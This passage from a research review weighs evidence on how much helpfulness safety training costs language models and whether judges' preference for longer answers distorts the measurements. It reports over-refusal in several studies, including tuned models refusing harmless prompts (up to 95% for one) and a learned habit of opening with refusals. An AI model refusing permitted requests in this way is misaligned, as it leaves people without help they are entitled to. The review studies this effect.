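needed coefficient = logit(w) ÷ t

Here w is the tuned version's win rate, logit(w) is its log-odds, ln(w ÷ (1 − w)), and t is the normalised length difference, which is negative if the tuned version writes less. For a win rate of 40% and a t of −0.6, the coefficient needed for length alone to explain the result is −0.405 ÷ −0.6 = 0.675. The invented judge in the earlier worked example had a coefficient of 0.5, so length alone could not explain its verdicts. Length bias explains even less, because only 0.2 of that coefficient exceeded what careful raters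 showed.

This calculation is informative only if the sample is large. If the 40% came from 300 comparisons, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 34.5% to 45.5%, and the needed coefficient could be between 0.30 and 1.07, a range that includes 0.5. With 2,000 comparisons, the coefficient's range would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.83, which just excludes 0.5.

If the tuned version writes more and still loses, the length coefficient needed to explain the loss is negative, and a judge that favours length would understate the loss. If both versions were each compared with a third model instead of with each other, the change in log-odds replaces logit(w) and the change in relative length replaces t.

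When a paper gives no lengths, a weaker form of the test still works. In the AlpacaEval regression, the length term levels off as the length difference grows and never exceeds its coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, length alone could therefore produce only win rates between 37.8% and 62.2%. The absolute value of a published win rate's log-odds is the smallest coefficient that would let length explain it.

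Refusals can mislead both forms of the test, so a researcher should ideally run it only on prompts that both versions answered.

### Scores that barely moved

The oldest of these estimates shows no drop. Bianchi and colleagues had ChatGPT compare their models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the first 300 AlpacaEval prompts. Meta's LLaMA 7B won 30.2% of comparisons without safety examples and between 30.8% and 34.2% with them. The differences are within the margin of error and don't grow steadily with the amount of safety data. Accuracy on BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA was at most 0.3 points lower with 2,000 safety examples than with none.

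An unchanged judged score can also hide a loss. If the safety examples had made answers 0.3 standard deviations longer, a judge with a length coefficient of 0.5 would have offset a real loss of about 3 points. If the examples had made answers shorter, the tuned models would have been slightly better than their scores. The scores were published without answer lengths, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

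The team also used a reward model trained on human judgements of answer quality. It usually scored the safety-tuned models above the original, but most of its prompts were harmful or controversial, so the result mainly shows that it gave safer answers higher scores. If those answers were short refusals, they scored higher despite their length. On 50 ordinary instructions, the reward model slightly favoured the original model, by a margin close to chance.

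Two of the authors compared answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. They found no large drop in quality on ordinary instructions, but on XSTest they often preferred the original model because the tuned ones refused. The evidence for that loss doesn't depend on a model judge, but it comes from two readers and 50 prompts.

### Preference training on sensitive prompts

In a newer comparison, *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found mixed results across seven models. They trained each model with DPO on 6,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, a baseline they called HHTUNE. Google's Gemma 4 31B then compared the tuned and original models' answers to sensitive prompts, such as questions about crime, privacy or self-harm.

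The judge found the tuned version significantly more helpful only for the two Llama models. It preferred the original for Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, and found no clear difference for the other three. For every model, it rated the tuned and original answers equally harmless in at least 94% of comparisons. The training hardly changed safety by this measure, so the losses on Phi-4 and Qwen3.5 27B are poor evidence of how much helpfulness a model loses when it is made safer. These scores are also reported without answer lengths.

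The team's main method, SHARD, tries to make safe answers more useful. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, uses the new prompt to improve its original answer, then trains on the improved answers. The table gives the tuned model's win rate against the original model, with ties split evenly. The last column gives the smallest length coefficient at which length would explain the whole result.

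| Model | Win rate after SHARD | Smallest coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 2.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.8% | 1.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 1.47 |
| Phi-4 | 72.7% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 69.7% | 0.83 |
| Mistral 24B | 42.0% | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.8% | 0.54 |

There is good reason to suspect that length helped SHARD. Its instructions are to keep any refusal and add helpful content, which makes the answer longer. The team also used Gemma 4 to select the training data, keeping only the revised answers it judged more helpful than the originals. Any preference Gemma had for length could therefore have influenced both the training and the final scores.

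Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' medical comparisons also used Gemma 4 31B as the judge, and they give a rough idea of how much length affects its verdicts. For the three fine-tunes whose answers were much longer than their base models' answers, length matching lowered the log-odds of winning by 0.5 to 0.7, although few cases remained after matching.

Fully explaining the three largest gains from SHARD by length would take at least twice that much, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless it affects Gemma far more strongly on sensitive prompts. The gains for Phi-4 and Qwen3.5 27B are only a little above the range, so length could account for much of them.

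The two Mistral losses are small enough that length could explain them, but only if training shortened those answers. One example suggests a real loss of content. Both versions of Mistral 24B declined a harmful request, but the original then named specific legal courses and practice sites, while the tuned version offered only vague help.

Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma's helpfulness verdicts with human judgments on 50 pairs, and Gemma matched the human majority 75.5% of the time. They also had two other models rejudge four of the seven comparisons, and those models agreed with Gemma on 74% to 92% of pairs. Neither check compared agreement on pairs where the longer answer won with agreement on pairs where the shorter one did. The agreement between models doesn't rule out length bias, because judges that all favour longer answers would also agree with one another.

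### Replacing refusals with fuller answers

Several studies change how a model refuses and measure the effect on its helpfulness. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts with those of the starting model. Stronger safety training generally made the model safer but lowered its win rate.

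The team suspected that the training had made words such as "Unfortunately" more likely whatever the user asked. To measure this, they gave the models from before and after the safety stage 500 strings of random tokens. At each of the first 20 positions in the answer, they averaged the change in the scores that the model assigns to every possible next token:

bᵢ = average of (score after safety training − score before it), at position i

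Tokens that begin refusals gained much more than others, even though the random prompts contained no requests. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with such words didn't solve the problem. Subtracting bᵢ from the scores during generation, without any further training, raised one model's win rate against the starting model from 59% to 67% while safety stayed high.

The experiment changed only the scores for the first 20 tokens, so it is good evidence that a learned habit of refusing had lowered the judged score. It doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing content and how much from shorter answers. The gain is 0.34 in log-odds, so with a length coefficient of 0.5, answers would have to become about 0.7 standard deviations longer for length to explain all of it. That is possible if full answers replaced short refusals. Tran and colleagues also found that some answers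 lost their opening apology but remained unhelpful, so the count of refusals improved more than the judged score.

OpenAI tried to avoid unhelpful refusals during training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the reward for an answer to a safety-related prompt is the product of its helpfulness, h, and its safety, s, each between 0 and 1:

r = h × s

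An unsafe answer with s = 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe answer with general advice might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model, and if it scored longer answers higher, training would also have encouraged longer answers.

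The team trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either refuse or comply, and the other trained with the new reward. For each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, three to five people compared the two versions' answers without knowing which version wrote which. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's.

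If the remaining 17% were ties, the refusal-trained version's win rate is 38.5%. This estimates how much helpfulness refusal training loses unnecessarily, since the other version was at least as safe. It doesn't measure the full alignment tax, because both versions had safety training.

The log-odds of 38.5% are −0.47. LMSYS's length coefficient for Chatbot Arena voters was 0.267. If OpenAI's reviewers had a similar one, length could explain the result only if the refusal-trained version's answers were about 1.8 standard deviations shorter on average. If the effect of length levels off, a coefficient of 0.267 could not explain the result. Some individual pairs may well differ that much. In the paper's examples, OpenAI's o3 refused one request in eight words, while GPT-5 declined a similar one with more than 100 words of general safety advice and offers of other help. But the 2,000 prompts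 also included harmless ones, which both versions could often answer in full.

Yuan and colleagues also had a model score helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 prompts. The judge was instructed to give a hard refusal a 1, safety education a 2, and concrete alternatives a 3. On malicious prompts, the new training raised the average by more than a point. Even a judge that ignored length would show much of that gain, because the scoring rules give higher scores for the content that the newly trained model adds to a refusal.

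These averages leave out unsafe answers, so they cover somewhat different prompts for the two versions. The human comparison avoids this problem because it includes every pair.

### Judged scores beside right answers

A test with known correct answers can help show whether a drop in judge scores is real. *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four safety methods on three 7B models, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench, where a judge scores open-ended answers out of 10. The methods add learned prompts or change how the model picks its words, but they leave its weights unchanged, so they aren't strictly safety fine-tunes.

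Accuracy on GSM8K fell in all 12 combinations of model and method, and the MT-Bench score fell in 11. Since length bias can't lower the accuracy, it is unlikely that these methods cost nothing and only looked harmful to the judge. But the sizes of the two drops often disagree:

| Model and method | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DRO | 51.0% | 42.5% | 5.91 | 6.20 |
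| Mistral 7B, HiRoute | 51.0% | 48.0% | 5.91 | 5.86 |
| Vicuna 7B, RPO | 11.3% | 10.3% | 4.56 | 2.56 |
| Zephyr 7B, DRO | 22.0% | 19.3% | 6.04 | 3.42 |

With DRO, which learns a safety prompt, Mistral solved fewer problems but the judge scored it higher. Vicuna with RPO, another learned prompt, lost only one point on GSM8K but 2 of its 4.56 points on the judge-scored MT-Bench. It also gave any information in only 40.5% of its answers to factual questions, down from 100%, and refused 23.3% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 1.3%, so non-answers probably caused much of the MT-Bench drop.

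Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, measured how much usefulness a model loses under seven defences against attempts to get around its safety training. Some of the defences filter or alter the prompt, and two fine-tune the model. To avoid relying on a judge's ratings, they measured usefulness with 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 10 from each of 57 subjects.

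Two defences that add text to the prompt cut Llama 2's accuracy from 31% to 2% and 3%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the drop. The model must usually have failed to answer in the required format, which counted as wrong. The same scoring rule explains Mistral 7B v0.2's apparent gain from 18% to 50% after safety fine-tuning, which came from learning to follow the format.

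GPT-4's accuracy also rose, from 77% to between 80% and 82%, with three defences that add text to the prompt. Its reasoning became 34% longer on average, and Mai and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning helped.

The fine-tuned models show how much an accuracy test can miss. The team counted refusals on 500 prompts that only seem harmful, half labelled harmless and half controversial. They counted any reply that contained a refusal, even if it also helped.

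| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 62% | 19% | 95% |
| Vicuna 7B | 48% | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 18% | 50% | 7% | 42% |

A model classified these replies only by whether they refused, so length bias in judging quality can't explain the increases.

### The estimates side by side

| Study | Model and safety method | Scorer | Result | Answer lengths with the score | Length correction |
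|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, 100 to 2,000 safety examples | ChatGPT | 30.2% before, 30.8% to 34.2% after, against a third model | Missing | None |
| Manoranjan and colleagues, HHTUNE | Seven models, preference training | Gemma 4 31B | Tuned version preferred for two models, original for two, unclear for three | Missing | None |
| Manoranjan and colleagues, SHARD | Same seven models, training on their own improved answers | Gemma 4 31B | 36.8% to 90.3% against the original | Missing | None |
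| Tran and colleagues | Alpaca 7B, preference training | GPT-4 | 59% against the starting model, 67% with the refusal habit reduced | Missing | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Model similar to o4-mini, refusal training | People | 38.5% against safe-completion training | Missing | None |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Three 7B models, four methods | MT-Bench judge | Lower in 11 of 12 cases | Missing | None |
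| Mai and colleagues | Seven models, seven defences | Answer key | From 29 points lower to 32 points higher | Only a percentage change for GPT-4 | Not needed |

The full test needs both a win rate and answer lengths, and none of the judged estimates in the table has both. For those with a win rate, the weaker test can show at most that length is not the sole cause of the measured loss.

*AlphaPO* (2025) reports raw win rates, length-controlled win rates and average lengths for models trained on general preferences rather than safety, which makes the effect of length visible. On Llama 3 8B, two training methods, DPO and SimPO, had almost the same raw win rate, 36.8% and 36.9%. With length controlled, SimPO led by 42.1% to 39.2% because its answers were shorter, averaging 1,759 characters compared with 1,885 for DPO. On Mistral 7B, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, and the correction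 reduced its lead from 9.0 points to 7.8.

Correcting for length can even reverse a result. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), which also didn't involve safety training, tried various methods on a very small Qwen model. Most of them raised the model's raw win rate, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate.

Another option is to score conciseness separately. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA 7B on a mixture of ordinary and safety data, then had Llama 3.1 70B judge conciseness apart from qualities such as factual accuracy and safety. The judge agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time on safety but only 63.2% on conciseness, its lowest agreement rate. Separate scores make a length preference easier to see, but a word count is more reliable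 than this judge's conciseness scores.

Researchers also can't fill in the missing lengths by assuming that safety training shortens answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked average answer length during training with a reward for safe answers. Two methods shortened answers by about a quarter, from 798 tokens to 587 and from 794 to 612. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, lengthened them from 748 to 793. The direction can therefore depend on the method, although these averages come from answers written during training and don't show how length changes on everyday requests.

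### Which estimates length bias could affect

A model judge's length bias doesn't affect scores from an answer key. These include the accuracy figures from Mai and colleagues, the GSM8K results in *HiRoute*, Bianchi and colleagues' three accuracy tests, and the reasoning losses measured by Huang and colleagues. Refusal rates are nearly as safe, although they depend on what the researchers count as a refusal. OpenAI's comparison used human reviewers instead of a model judge, but they may have had their own preference for length.

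Length bias could have affected SHARD's win rates and the 8-point gain that Tran and colleagues found. In both cases a model judge compared answers that probably differed in length, and a bias toward longer answers would have made the fuller ones look better than they were. Length is unlikely to explain SHARD's largest gains by itself, but it may have inflated them. Length bias could also have affected the Safety Costs from Yoon and colleagues, since the published length check covers only the gap between languages.

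The judged scores from Bianchi and colleagues, the HHTUNE results, the MT-Bench scores in *HiRoute* and SHARD's two losses on Mistral models can't be classified. Any of these methods could have made answers longer or shorter, so even the direction of a possible length bias is unknown. Counting the words in the saved answers would settle the direction.
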